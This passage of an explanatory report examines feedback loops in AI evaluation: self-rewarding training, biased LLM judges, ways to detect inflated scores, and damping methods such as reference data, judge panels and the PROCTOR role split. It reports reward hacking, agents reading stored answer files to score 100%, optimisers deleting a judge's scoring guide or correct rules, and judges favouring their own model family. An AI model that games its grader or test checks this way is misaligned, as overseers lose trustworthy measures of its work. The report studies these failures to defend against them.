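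Other methods use agreement in place of a judge. The model answers a question many times, and answers that match its other attempts earn a reward. This works if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake, but a model can also earn full reward by always giving the same answer. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-1.5B in this way on 64 exam questions with ten options each. The model settled mostly on the same letter for every question unless it received a large enough bonus for varied answers. In some versions, a bonus large enough to prevent this collapse was too small to reverse it once it had happened.

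*CoVerRL* (2026) calls a related problem the consensus trap and tries to avoid it by having one model both answer questions and check the answers. Majority votes supply rough labels for training the checker, which then removes answers that the model repeats consistently but gets wrong. The model's accuracy at checking its own answers rose from about 55% to over 85%, and the method beat other label-free methods by 4.7–5.9% on maths tests.

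Some theory also supports the favourable results. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that after a single round of self-rewarding, the error can be as large as roughly √(κ₀/n), where n is the number of samples and κ₀ is larger for a worse starting model. With more rounds, the effect of a poor start fades. But the model in this theory improves by rewarding the outputs it is most confident in. This helps if its confident answers are usually right, but does harm in cases like the single repeated letter, where confidence is unrelated to the question.

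In all the successful loops, the judges or checkers learned from something besides their own scores, such as how an answer was made or how often it recurred, and the researchers confirmed the gains on questions with known answers. That confirmation fails if the model can access the answers. In some of Wahi's early test runs, which involved no training, AI agents could open the files where Wahi had stored earlier results. Agents that used these files scored 100% on all six sets of tasks, compared with 35% to 89% for agents that did not.

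## Detecting a loop

A developer who suspects that a loop is inflating scores must check whether the scores are deserved and whether the loop produced them. Outside labels, such as human ratings or an answer key, can show whether the scores are deserved. To show that the loop produced them, the developer has to change something in the pipeline and see whether the next round differs. Someone who can see only the scores may notice warning signs but can't answer either question.

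### With outside labels

The most direct test uses a hidden anchor set, questions whose known answers never reach the generator or the judge. In each round, the generator answers the questions, the judge scores the responses as usual, and the developer plots the judge's pass rate next to the share of responses that are actually correct. In Zhou's experiment, the pass rate rose to 94% while the share of correct responses stayed near 20%.

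Measuring the gap between the judge's pass rate and the share of correct answers once is not enough to detect a loop, because a judge that passes 70% of answers when 40% are correct may simply be lenient. If the gap stays at 30 points in every round, the loop isn't widening it. If it grows to 40 and then 50 points, the generator is getting better at passing without getting better at the task.

Zhou also tracks the judge's discrimination, which is the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. This can reveal a poor judge even when the gap is small. If a generator is right 90% of the time and the judge accepts everything, the gap is only 10 points, but the discrimination is zero, so the verdicts can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

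A small set of questions is enough to detect a large gap between a judge's pass rate and the true accuracy. With 200 questions and a true accuracy of 20%, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or about 0.03, so the measured accuracy will usually fall between 14% and 26%. This is precise enough to show that a judge passing 94% of the answers is too lenient, but not to show whether accuracy rose by 3 points between two rounds. The developer would need about 1,400 new questions in each round for a 3-point change to equal two standard errors, or fewer if both rounds use the same questions.

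The answers also have to stay hidden. Kim's program for the table experiment blocked the loop from opening the folder with the correct tables and logged any attempts, but there were none. A developer can still leak information by using the anchor set to choose among versions of a model. If ten versions each answer 20% of questions correctly, the best of them will score about 24% on a set of 200 questions by luck.

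Setting aside some of the loop's own data for testing is not a substitute for testing on data from outside the loop. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024) points out that when a model learns repeatedly from an environment it influences, the data come to depend on the model, which violates the usual assumptions about data.

An anchor set only covers the kinds of task it contains, so a set of maths problems will not show that a chatbot's advice is becoming more flattering. For open-ended tasks, people have to supply the labels. Labelling 200 answers at five minutes each takes about 17 hours per round.

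Human ratings can also show whether a judge favours particular models. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had people and nine models rate 5,364 answers, and fitted an equation that in simplified form is

judge's score = δ + β · human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if a related model wrote it).

Here δ measures how generous the judge is to all models, and β measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. After accounting for both, γ measures the judge's preference for its own answers, and λ its preference for answers from other models in its family. For example, if δ is 0, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, and people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to an unrelated model's. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both their own answers and those of models in their families, while Llama 3 8B marked its own answers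 down.

The equation relies on human ratings, and noise in those ratings can look like bias. The three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was low (0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Suppose a judge's answers are 0.2 better than the others, the true β is 0.8, and half of the variation in human ratings is noise. The judge's scores for its own answers should be 0.16 higher, but the equation would attribute only 0.08 of that to quality and the other 0.08 to self-preference. Strong models would then look biased towards themselves and weak ones against themselves. This fits some of the results, though GPT-3.5, one of the older models, also favoured itself.

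### Why a judge's validation expires

Developers often validate a judge once, by checking how well it agrees with people about existing systems. High overall agreement can hide errors in ranking the best systems. UMBRELA, for example, ranked the full set of search systems well but the best 15 or 20 much less well. The top ten systems account for only 45 of the 2,775 pairs in that test, so a judge could reverse their order, rank every other pair correctly and still have a Kendall's tau of 0.97.

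The top of the judge's ranking is also where people pick winners, and where systems built around the judge are likely to end up. Checking the order there takes many labelled answers because the systems differ little in accuracy. To separate a system that is right 82% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time by two standard errors, a developer needs about 3,000 labelled answers from each, or fewer if both answer the same questions.

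Even a thorough check of a judge goes out of date as the outputs it scores change. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of ordinary wrong answers but 90% of those that cite an invented source, and only 5% of the wrong answers in the validation set cite one. The judge then accepts about 24% of the wrong answers in that set. If training on its scores raises the share of wrong answers with invented sources to 80%, the same judge accepts 76% of wrong answers, while its validation report still shows 24%.

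Zhou used a frozen copy of the original judge to measure how a model's answers changed during training. After an 8-billion-parameter model had trained on its own verdicts, the frozen judge accepted 93% of its wrong answers, up from 44%, although the number of wrong answers had hardly changed. Because the judge was the same in both tests, the increase must have come from changes in the answers.

The University of New Hampshire article on AI judges treats a leaderboard score as valid only for one evaluation cycle, one set of human ratings and the class of systems that passed the check. It recommends collecting new human grades in every cycle and testing the techniques developers are likely to adopt next. Clarke and Dietz's simulation with UMBRELA was a test of this kind.

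Repeated checks reduce the savings that make AI judges attractive. A developer with few labels could use most of them on the outputs that the judge scored highest in the latest round, since answers that exploit the judge are concentrated there. This would miss good answers that the judge wrongly rejects, so some labels should go to a random sample.

### With scores only

An observer without labels can at least measure concentration. If s_i is item i's share of the total score, the effective number of winners is

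1 / (s_1² + s_2² + … + s_n²).

The number is 5 when five items have equal shares and 1 when one item has everything. In the five-model ranking example, it is 3.9 when all judges count equally and falls to 2.8 after iteration.

Entropy, −Σ s_i log₂ s_i, works similarly but is more sensitive to small shares. In the same example, it falls from 2.12 to 1.75, compared with 2.32 for five equal shares. Both measures require very little computation.

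The main difficulty is that approval can be just as concentrated without a loop, if a few models really are better. If five independent experts each gave 42% of their approval to A and 42% to B because those two models were the best, the effective number of winners would also be 2.8. A steady fall in this number from round to round doesn't prove there is a loop either, because an accurate judge would also make it fall.

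Shrinking reward variance and falling output diversity are other common warning signs. They share this problem, and they can also come late. These are the figures for the chatbot whose judge gives 0.5 extra for opening with a compliment, when each selection has a very large number of candidates:

| Rounds of selection | Answers with a compliment | Variance of the reward | Effective number of styles |
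|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.023 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 45% | 0.062 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 94% | 0.014 | 1.1 |

Both measures rise at first because a rare habit adds variety as it becomes more common. By the time they fall below their starting values, nearly all outputs have the habit. Counting specific features in each round, such as length, bullet points and opening phrases, would give an earlier warning, but only about features someone thought to count.

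An observer who can see each judge's votes as well as the totals can also test for family preference without labels. The observer can use Awuni and colleagues' method of comparing a family's support from its own judge with its support from the other judges.

The average family preference of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the AlpacaEval top ten that Awuni and colleagues looked at. But the test requires every judge to vote on every pair. Each pair must also be judged in both orders, because the judges picked a different winner in 55% of pairs when the order changed. The test also can't detect a preference that all the judges share, such as one for long answers.

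### What recommender data can show

Film websites have a similar problem because people watch and rate the films a site recommends, and the site bases its next recommendations on those ratings. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) tried to recover people's own preferences from a single table of ratings, with no record of what the site had recommended.

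They treat each observed rating as a true preference plus the effect of recommendations, which in turn depend on the observed ratings. A standard technique called singular value decomposition breaks the table into patterns, such as a shared liking for science fiction, and gives each one a strength. In their model, the loop turns a true strength of σ into

σ / (1 − ασ²),

where α reflects how often people follow the recommendations. At α = 1, a pattern with a true strength of 0.5 appears as 0.67, while one with a strength of 0.9 appears as 4.7. The loop therefore exaggerates strong patterns far more than weak ones, and the method reverses the formula to get the original strengths back.

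Sinha and colleagues then calculated what share of ratings seemed to be affected by feedback. As expected, the share was lower for Jester, a collection of joke ratings made without a recommender (4–5%), than for Netflix (27%) or the film site MovieLens (28–38%). In a music experiment, it was also lower, as expected, when listeners couldn't see how often others had downloaded each song (11%) than when they could (15%).

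However, the method may mistake real shared taste for feedback, a confounder that also affects the concentration measures. The beer and wine ratings scored 15–22%, compared with 12% for fine foods. This surprised the researchers, who suggested that common features, such as a wine's age or a beer's strength, might be responsible. The method also assumes that recommendations have a limited effect on the data, which might hold in the first round or two of a scoring loop, but not after ten rounds of training on selected outputs.

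A loop is easier to detect with a record of each round. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) traces the loop over time. Recommendations affect which items people rate, the ratings change the system's estimate of their preferences, and that estimate determines the next recommendations. The paper uses this chain to derive a correction that provably breaks the loop. For a scoring pipeline, a similar record would show which outputs the judge saw in each round, how it scored them and which ones the pipeline kept. Saving this record takes little effort, but reconstructing it later may be impossible.

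### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

Agreement between several judges is stronger evidence that their scores are sound when the judges make mistakes independently. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and each of three judges accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the judges err independently, an answer that all three accept is right 96% of the time. If they always give the same verdict, it is right only 75% of the time, the same as an answer accepted by a single judge.

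Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 items that asked how two sentences were logically related. For each item, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 items and were right on 91% of them, while Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right on more than 99.9%. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%.

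Some of these "errors" may be reasonable, because Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed about. To check whether such items explained the correlation, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. None of 10,000 shuffles produced a correlation as high as the real one.

Shared errors also make differences look more statistically significant than they are. Hossain and colleagues compared better and worse answers in thousands of simulated samples of 100 items, with ten judges voting on each item. In 28% of the samples from one category, the difference was significant when they counted every vote as separate evidence but not when they counted each item once. It is safer to count each item once, however many judges vote on it.

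Collecting more votes can make a ranking's confidence intervals less accurate if the ranking ignores differences in the judges' reliability. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the intervals from such a ranking narrowed around the wrong values as votes were added, so they contained the true scores less and less often.

A low correlation doesn't prove safety. Hossain and colleagues found that when mistakes are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable.

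Testing judges with deliberately planted errors takes less work than labeling a full set of outputs. *JuryProbe* (2026) measures how often reference-free judges miss the same corrupted factual claims, and sends high-risk approvals to be checked against evidence. However, planted errors may not resemble the ones a loop produces. For example, a panel of judges that catches a wrong date may still approve a flawed argument that a generator has learned to make persuasive to that panel.

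### With control of the pipeline

If model A's share of the score rises in every round, A may be improving, or its high score in one round may be raising its score in the next. The record of scores would look the same either way. An answer key could show that A's score is too high, but the judges might have overrated A from the start without any loop. To show that a loop is causing the rise, the developer has to deliberately change the loop and see whether the next round's scores change too.

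In a ranking with saved votes, this requires only a new calculation. In the five-model example, where A and B favour each other, some simple changes have these effects:

| Change | A | B | C, D and E, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (judges weighted by score) | 42% | 42% | 6% |
| All judges count equally | 33% | 33% | 11% |
| A no longer judges | 45% | 17% | 12% |
| A and B may not vote for each other | 17% | 17% | 22% |

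Without A's vote, B's share falls from 42% to 17%, so most of B's score depended on A. Weighting the votes equally lowers A's and B's shares by 9 percentage points each, which is the amount that iteration added.

The last row overcorrects. A and B fall below the other models because all their trust now goes to them. Comparing only votes from outside the pair is fairer. C, D and E each split their trust equally among the models they can vote for, so their votes give A and B no lead. Varying the damping factor is another quick test of how much a lead depends on iteration, but it also shrinks deserved leads.

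Replacing the judges can also help detect a loop, but mainly when the result changes. Awuni and colleagues found that the choice of panel changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel balanced between model families. If the result stays the same, the new judge may share the old one's weakness. In Zhou's work, wrong answers trained to score well with one judge also scored well with judges from other companies.

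These tests require some idea of where the feedback might be. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, developed a method for systems too complicated for that. They define feedback as the difference between a model's next prediction and the one it would have made if it had never published its current prediction. Nobody can observe both, so they add a small random number ν to each published prediction and see whether the next predictions follow it:

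feedback strength = Cov(next prediction, ν) / Var(ν).

If answers given an extra point at random score on average 0.3 points higher in the next round than the other answers, the feedback strength is 0.3. Correlating one round's scores with the next would not show this, because good answers tend to score well both times. The extra points are unrelated to quality, so apart from chance, they can affect the next scores only through feedback.

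The standard error of the estimated feedback strength is roughly the natural spread of the next scores divided by the product of the noise's spread and √n, where n is the number of items. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, then 6,400 items give a standard error of 0.05, enough to detect a feedback strength of 0.1. Halving the noise would disturb users less but require four times as many items for the same standard error.

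Wager and colleagues tested the method on about 100,000 records from a search engine's classifier and recovered the approximate shape of the feedback. They had added that feedback themselves, so the test shows that the method can work but not how much feedback the live system had.

Adding noise to individual scores works well for rankings, where the same items return in the next round. It works less well for training, because a higher score for one answer can change how the model writes all its other answers. A developer can instead start with two identical copies of the generator and train each on its own outputs, selected by the judge for the first copy and at random for the second. In the earlier bullet-point example, bulleted answers would become more common in the first copy but stay near 50% in the second. Training on a model's own text can reduce variety even without a judge, but this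 affects both copies, so it shouldn't be mistaken for the judge's effect. The comparison requires a second training run, and preferably several pairs of runs, since two copies can also drift apart by chance.

A pipeline that handles each request separately can test for a loop by replacing some of the judge's selections with random ones. For instance, a writing tool that revises drafts could pick the draft to revise at random for 5% of requests and let the judge pick it for the rest. If the final drafts from the judge's picks get much higher scores from the judge than those from the random picks, but no higher scores from human readers, the selection is raising the judge's scores without improving the writing.

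## Damping a loop

In PageRank, uniform damping stops a group of models from taking the whole score, but it shrinks deserved leads as much as undeserved ones. Developers can damp a loop more selectively by adding something the loop's scores did not produce, such as human judgments, original training data, a judge with different aims, or a rule that no judge can overrule.

### Trusted members in a ranking

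*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) introduced the algorithm that EigenBench uses. It was designed for file-sharing networks, where strangers download files from one another and some share fakes. Each member scores every other member by subtracting the number of bad downloads from the number of good ones, with zero as the minimum. Dividing these scores by their total gives that member's row of the trust matrix T.

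The designers also list a few members they already trust, such as the network's founders. The scores then follow

t = (1 − a) · tT + a · p,

where a is a number between 0 and 1, and p divides its weight equally among the pre-trusted members and gives everyone else zero. This is PageRank's formula with a damping factor of 1 − a, except that the random jumps go only to pre-trusted members. A hundred fake members get nothing from these jumps, so they end up with no score at all unless a real member trusts one of them.

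In the five-model example, A and B get 83% of the score without damping, and 73% when a is 0.15 and the jumps go to all five models. If the jumps go only to C because people have checked its judgments, A and B fall to 64%. C then gets 20%, while D and E get 8% each, although the models' votes do not favor C over D or E. If the developer had trusted A instead, A and B would get 87%, more than without damping. Kamvar and colleagues warn against this mistake and suggest that a network choose very few pre-trusted members, but they leave the method of choosing them to later research.

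The EigenTrust simulations had 63 honest members, three of them pre-trusted, and a varying number of malicious ones. When 40% of the network was malicious and those members all vouched for one another, about 87% of downloads were fake if members chose sources at random, compared with about 10% if they used EigenTrust. Honest mistakes alone would have made about 5% of downloads bad. Without the pre-trusted members, the malicious members could raise their scores a lot by vouching for one another.

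Some attacks still worked:

- **Camouflage.** Malicious members shared good files half of the time to earn trust. With 20 of them among 73 members, 28% of downloads were fake.
- **Spies.** Some malicious members shared only good files and gave all their trust to the ones sharing fakes. About 5,000 fake downloads then cost the group some 400 good uploads, compared with more than 1,000 under camouflage. (The spy simulation had twice as many malicious members, which may explain part of the difference.)
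- **New identities.** The system reserves 10% of downloads for members with no trust, so that newcomers have a chance. An attacker with thousands of fresh identities can take most of that 10%.
- **Rare harm.** A member that shares one virus in every hundred files keeps its good reputation.

The spy attack matters most for AI judges because it can happen without bad intent. A strong model can earn trust with good answers and then pass that trust to weaker models in its family through an ordinary bias toward them. Checking the strong model's answers would not reveal this, so a developer should also check its votes before putting it on the trusted list.

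The simulations are better evidence about file sharing than about language models. A person who downloads a file can usually tell whether it works, so an honest vote reflects a check. A judge without a reference answer has no such check, and pre-trusted members can't correct a mistake they also make.

Kamvar and colleagues also ran a simulation with 20 members, all honest. When everyone downloaded from the highest-scoring source available, popular members kept gaining trust until one was on course to serve nearly every request it could answer. A different member became dominant in each run, so luck probably decided much of the outcome. When members instead chose sources with probability proportional to score, the most popular one handled only 8% of downloads, against an equal share of 5%. This rule kept out fakes just as well. A scoring pipeline can use the same rule with almost no extra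 work by sampling outputs in proportion to their scores instead of always keeping the top one. In repeated training, however, this only slows the effect of a biased judge, as the compliment example showed.

### People as the fallback

Chang and colleagues use human judges in a similar way in a variant of EigenBench, which they call teleportation. Each person k compares the models' answers, which gives a list of trust shares, h_k. The scores then follow

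t = (1 − w) · tT + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …,

where w_k is the weight of person k and w is the sum of these weights. At w = 0 only the models' votes count, and at w = 1 only the people's do.

Chang and colleagues showed this with six models and two people. The scores the models gave generally fell between those the two people gave, so giving human scores more weight could raise or lower a model's score, depending on which person's scores were used. Adding more people would reduce the influence of any one person's taste, but not of a taste they all share.

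They did not test teleportation against their greenbeards, the models that vote for answers containing a secret word. In the earlier example, two greenbeards among five models took 80% of the score. If people give those two only 10% of their trust, the greenbeards still get 48% of the score with a human weight of 30%. With a weight of 50% they get 33%, more than three times the share that people would give them.

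If people's verdicts deserve half the weight, a developer might reasonably drop the models' votes. The main reason to keep them is precision, since a person can judge a few dozen scenarios in a sitting, while the models can judge thousands. Teleportation therefore suits a panel whose votes are roughly sound but need a correction, and is a weak defence against a group of models that votes for itself.

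### Original data in every round of training

In retraining, the outside source can be a fixed set of reference data, either human-made or from the starting model. Ferbach and colleagues add it to the loop as follows:

p_{t+1}(x) = [1 / (1 + λ)] · p_ref(x) + [λ / (1 + λ)] · p_t(x) · H_t(x).

Here p_ref is the distribution of the reference data, and H_t(x) is the factor by which selection alone would change the probability of output x. The parameter λ is the weight of the selected outputs relative to the reference data, so the two have equal weight when λ = 1.

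They prove two things about a loop that starts from the reference distribution. The average of e^r, where r is the judge's reward, stays above its starting value by at least a fixed amount, so the judge's preferences still have an effect. And if λ < 1/(K − 1), where K is the number of candidates in each selection, the distance from the reference data has a limit:

D(p_t‖p_ref) ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1)).

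D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The limit exists because one selection can multiply an output's probability by at most K. If selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, the reference data dilutes them faster than selection can multiply them. No output can then become more than 1 / (1 − λ(K − 1)) times as common as it was in the reference data. With two candidates and three-quarters reference data, the limit is 1.5 times, so a habit found in 10% of the reference answers could never exceed 15%.

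Half reference data is too little for this guarantee, even with two candidates, but the loop can still settle. Take the compliment example again, with its 10% starting share, 0.5 extra reward and very large number of candidates. If half of the training data always comes from the original chatbot, the share x of answers with compliments settles where

x = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 1.65x / (1 + 0.65x).

The solution is about 19%, and the loop nearly reaches it in ten rounds. Without reference data, compliments would be at 94% by then and still rising. Smaller amounts of reference data help much less:

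| Reference data in each round | Answers with a compliment once the loop settles |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 20% | 57% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 80% | 12% |

A habit that starts out very rare stays rare only if the share of reference data is above a threshold. Suppose one answer in 10,000 originally opens with a compliment. With 50% reference data, the habit settles at about three in 10,000, but with 20% it spreads to about half of all answers. The threshold is 39%, or 1 − e^(−0.5), because below that level selection multiplies a rare habit faster than the reference data dilutes it. A stronger preference raises the threshold, to 86% if the judge gives 2 extra points instead of 0.5. A small, fixed share of human data may therefore not be enough to counter a judge with strong biases.

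In Ferbach and colleagues' image experiment, selecting images by a classifier's confidence made the mix of categories more uneven. With two parts real photos to one part selected images, the mix stayed roughly even, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

The method limits good changes as well as bad ones. If the judge had given the extra 0.5 for checked arithmetic, that improvement would also have stopped at 19%. The loop preserves patterns in the reference data too. Even if the judge heavily penalized compliments, they could not fall below 5% in the half-and-half mix, because the original answers would keep supplying them.

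Clean reference data may also become harder to find. Ferbach and colleagues note that LAION-5B, a large collection of web images, already contains AI-generated ones. If people or models selected those images before they went online, a new scrape of the web could bring the selectors' preferences back into the loop in data labeled as real.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Reinforcement learning usually limits drift with the penalty described earlier, weighted by β, instead of with extra data. In the compliment example, a β of about 0.68 gives an ideal result of 19%, the same as using half reference data. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the ideal result to 94%.

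The penalty needs no new data, but it needs a copy of the starting model, whose biases become part of the anchor. It works over many rounds only if the developer keeps measuring the distance from that original model. If β is 1 and the developer instead measures the distance from the latest model in each round, each round multiplies the odds of a compliment by 1.65, the same as retraining with no penalty.

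Neither method determines where the developer should stop. Quality rises before overoptimisation makes it fall, so a penalty strong enough to prevent the fall could also prevent some of the rise. Choosing β well therefore requires a measure of quality from outside the loop.

### More judges

A panel of judges can reduce the influence of one judge's mistakes when no model has been trained against the panel. Zhou had three models judge wrong programs written by Qwen3-1.7B. Individually, the judges accepted 45%, 60% and 26% of the programs. All three accepted 16%, compared with the 7% expected if their errors had been independent. Requiring a unanimous vote will also reject more correct programs, because any one judge can veto them.

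Panels do much worse once a generator has learned to satisfy a judge. Zhou explains this with a simple model in which each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks. Suppose three judges each accept an ordinary wrong answer 30% of the time and a polished one 90% of the time, and otherwise decide independently:

| Rule | Ordinary wrong answer accepted | Polished wrong answer accepted |
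|---|---|---|
| One judge | 30% | 90% |
| Two of three | 22% | 97% |
| All three | 3% | 73% |

The unanimous rule seems to work very well on ordinary answers but poorly on polished ones. Zhou proves that the same problem affects every rule under which an extra vote of approval never counts against an answer, including averages, majorities and unanimous votes. If training makes wrong answers more plausible to all the judges, the acceptance rate for those answers can't fall under any of these rules and will usually rise.

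The proof depends on the judges responding to the same signs of plausibility. Zhou's measurements suggest that they largely do. Training a model on its own verdicts produced 255 wrong answers that all three judges newly accepted. On 117 of those problems, no judge had accepted the model's earlier answer. A judge that used other evidence, for example by running the code, could still reject a plausible wrong answer.

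The results for reward models are similar. Zhou cites studies from 2023 and 2024 that found that averaging or otherwise combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. A panel is therefore worth having if the extra cost is small, but a developer should assume that training against it will remove much of its protection.

### Alternating between conflicting rewards

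A panel usually combines its verdicts into one score. Averaging two rewards produces a third fixed reward, which the loop will then maximise. If a developer instead picks one of the two rewards at random for each selection, both preferences stay active.

Falahati and colleagues analyse a loop that uses reward r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise. Their result requires that the outputs that score near the top on r₁ do not overlap with those near the top on r₂, that the starting model can produce both kinds, and that the share of all other outputs shrinks in every round. The final share a of the outputs that r₁ favours then satisfies

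(q − κ₁) / (1 − κ₁) ≤ a ≤ q / (1 − κ₂).

κ₁ and κ₂ measure leakage, or how much each reward also supports the other reward's favourites. If each reward scores its own favourites 2 points higher than the other's, and all favourites of one kind score equally, then κ₁ and κ₂ are both e^(−2), or about 0.14. With q = 0.5, the final share is then between 42% and 58%. As leakage approaches zero, the final share approaches q.

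The researchers tested this on the CIFAR-10 image generator, with two rewards that each favoured a different category of picture. They measured variety with entropy, which I convert here into an equivalent number of equally common categories:

| How the loop chose its reward | Equivalent number of categories |
|---|---|
| One reward only | 1.0 |
| Two rewards, 30:70 | 1.0 |
| Two rewards, 40:60 | 2.2 |
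| Two rewards, 50:50 | 3.0 |
| Five rewards, equal chances | 5.4 |

The 30:70 result is much worse than the theory suggests. With little leakage, about 30% of the images should have come from one category and 70% from the other, equivalent to 1.8 categories, but nearly all came from one. The theory makes the same idealised assumptions as that of Ferbach and colleagues, so a real generator may lose a minority style that should survive according to the theorem. Image quality also improved with more rewards, which is not very surprising because the loop was otherwise producing almost only one kind of picture.

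Falahati and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with two rewards that preferred different answer lengths. The further apart the two target lengths were, the more varied the model's answers stayed in length.

Alternating rewards prevents concentration but does not make the surviving outputs correct. If one judge prefers formal answers and another prefers casual ones, the loop keeps both styles, but invented sources will spread in both if both judges score them highly. Someone must also choose q, and the image results suggest that a preference with well under half of the selections may not survive.

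### Judges that answer first

Zhou's most effective change was to make the judge write its own answer first. This cut the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-4B accepted in school maths from 71.9% to 1.2%.

If the judge works independently and accepts only an exact match, it approves a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts, is therefore at most

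1 − (its accuracy on the problems that the generator got wrong).

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems when it could reason, which puts the limit near 7%. Zhou also tried a stricter version, in which the judge never sees the generator's answer and a program compares it with the judge's own. This version accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones.

More importantly for a loop, the protection lasted through training. When Zhou used the blind judge's verdicts as the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three training runs. In a separate test with Gemma-3-12B as the generator, Qwen3-4B accepted 62–64% of the wrong answers from two runs whose scores had become inflated, but 1% or less when it had to solve the same problems blind. The blind solver again had more room to reason than the ordinary judges, which probably explains some of the improvement,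 but a developer would benefit either way.

Having a judge commit to its own solution before scoring helps only if the judge can solve the task. When judges picked the best of 16 programs, this step cut the gap between their approval and the programs' true pass rate from 38 to 23 points for Qwen3-8B, but raised it from 59 to 64 points for the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B. A judge that relies on its own wrong solution can score less accurately than one that only reads the generator's solution.

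Shared mistakes weaken the method too. Problems that the generator gets wrong are often hard for the judge as well. Suppose the judge solves 70% of them and, when it fails, gives the same wrong answer as the generator 60% of the time. It would then accept 18% of the generator's wrong answers, and training would reward the generator for them. If the same model plays both roles and learns in both, the generator and judge could drift towards the same mistakes, as happened in the experiment where a model learned to give the same letter for every question.

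A strong judge that answers the question before scoring is in effect writing an answer key with a few errors. This works well in mathematics, where a program can compare two final answers. It is much harder to apply to essays or advice, because two good answers may have little in common. Zhou suggests that judges could instead commit to a list of criteria or a set of tests, but leaves this to future work.

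### Checks that overrule the judge

Wahi keeps the judge but takes away its power to approve a change alone. His system for improving instructions, PROCTOR, divides the work among four roles:

| Role | What it does | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Explains why test cases failed | Propose new wording |
| Optimiser | Drafts a small change | Run tests or apply the change |
| Teacher | Grades the draft against written criteria | Edit or apply the draft |
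| Orchestrator | Runs tests and applies approved changes | Apply a draft that failed a check or that the Teacher rejected |

The first three are language models without tools. A draft must pass mechanical checks before the Teacher sees it, and the Teacher's approval can't reverse a failed check. The Orchestrator then applies the change and keeps it only if the pass rate on the training cases doesn't fall. If three attempts fail, it restores the last good version.

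A simple check that the judge still returned readable ratings would probably have stopped the optimiser that deleted the judge's scoring guide. It would have rejected the deletion regardless of the effect on the average error.

Other failures that Wahi describes would be harder to stop. One optimiser added a standard passage to every contract explanation. That passage could satisfy format checks, and it would also satisfy the pass-rate rule, because a judge model supplies the rate. The same is true of the deletions by the optimiser that removed correct tax rules to agree with a wrong label. Separating the roles helps only if at least one role has information the others lack.

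The pass-rate rule is also weak on small test sets. Wahi's sets have 9 to 100 cases, and rerunning an unchanged test can change the result by one case. In a set of 17, that is 6 percentage points, so a change that breaks one case could easily look harmless. The system therefore also warns when results improve on the training cases but not on a separate set.

Two of Wahi's measures deal with cheating directly. Each agent runs in an isolated workspace, so it can't open files that contain earlier answers. The test sets also include "canary" cases that no honest agent can pass. For example, the stored answer to one question might be a random string, so an agent that gives that string must have found the answers.

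The optimiser can still learn what the Teacher approves. It normally starts afresh in each iteration, but it retains the Teacher's objections during the three attempts. Wahi acknowledges that it can use these objections to satisfy the grader instead of improving the work. His account is a field report based on single runs, so it is better evidence that these problems occur in practice than of how many the design prevents.

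Developers can also withhold information from a judge. If a judge reads the generator's reasoning as well as its answer, training may reward reasoning that sounds careful even when it had little to do with the answer. Hiding the reasoning removes that incentive, but may also hide an error that the judge would have caught. The experiments on revision showed how much harm a judge can do when it hasn't seen the instructions. It makes sense to withhold what the generator can use to persuade the judge, while still showing the judge what it needs to check the work.

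### Can a system copy its own safeguards?

Dietz argues that developers can copy an evaluator's methods into the systems it scores, and this argument applies to most of these safeguards. The University of New Hampshire article extends it to judges from different model families and to hidden labels. Once a system contains a safeguard or has trained against it, passing that safeguard is no longer independent evidence. The article exempts only human judgment.

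For panels, the model that Zhou trained to satisfy three judges at once, without any gain in accuracy, supports this.

The argument is weaker for safeguards that measure the right thing. If a developer builds a proof checker into a system that writes mathematical proofs, the checker no longer provides a separate test of the system, but the system's proofs are valid, as the developer intended. A judge that answers the question itself before scoring is an intermediate case. A generator that copies the judge's answers will be right about as often as the judge, so copying helps until the generator is as accurate as the judge. After that, the loop rewards the generator for repeating the judge's mistakes.

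A program check is therefore an exception to Dietz's argument when passing the check is the same as doing the task. Most checks cover only part of the task, and the more a check leaves out, the more the argument applies. For example, a program that passes ten tests may have the ten expected results hard-coded, and an answer that meets a minimum length may be padding.

Secret test sets are a partial exception, depending mostly on where the answers came from. If a language model wrote the labels, a developer with a similar model can produce much the same labels without seeing them. Clarke's team did roughly this when its system beat UMBRELA's grading with a different prompt. Answers that were written by people or decided by events are harder for a system to recreate. The article recommends using such material, including human-written lists of the facts a good answer should contain.

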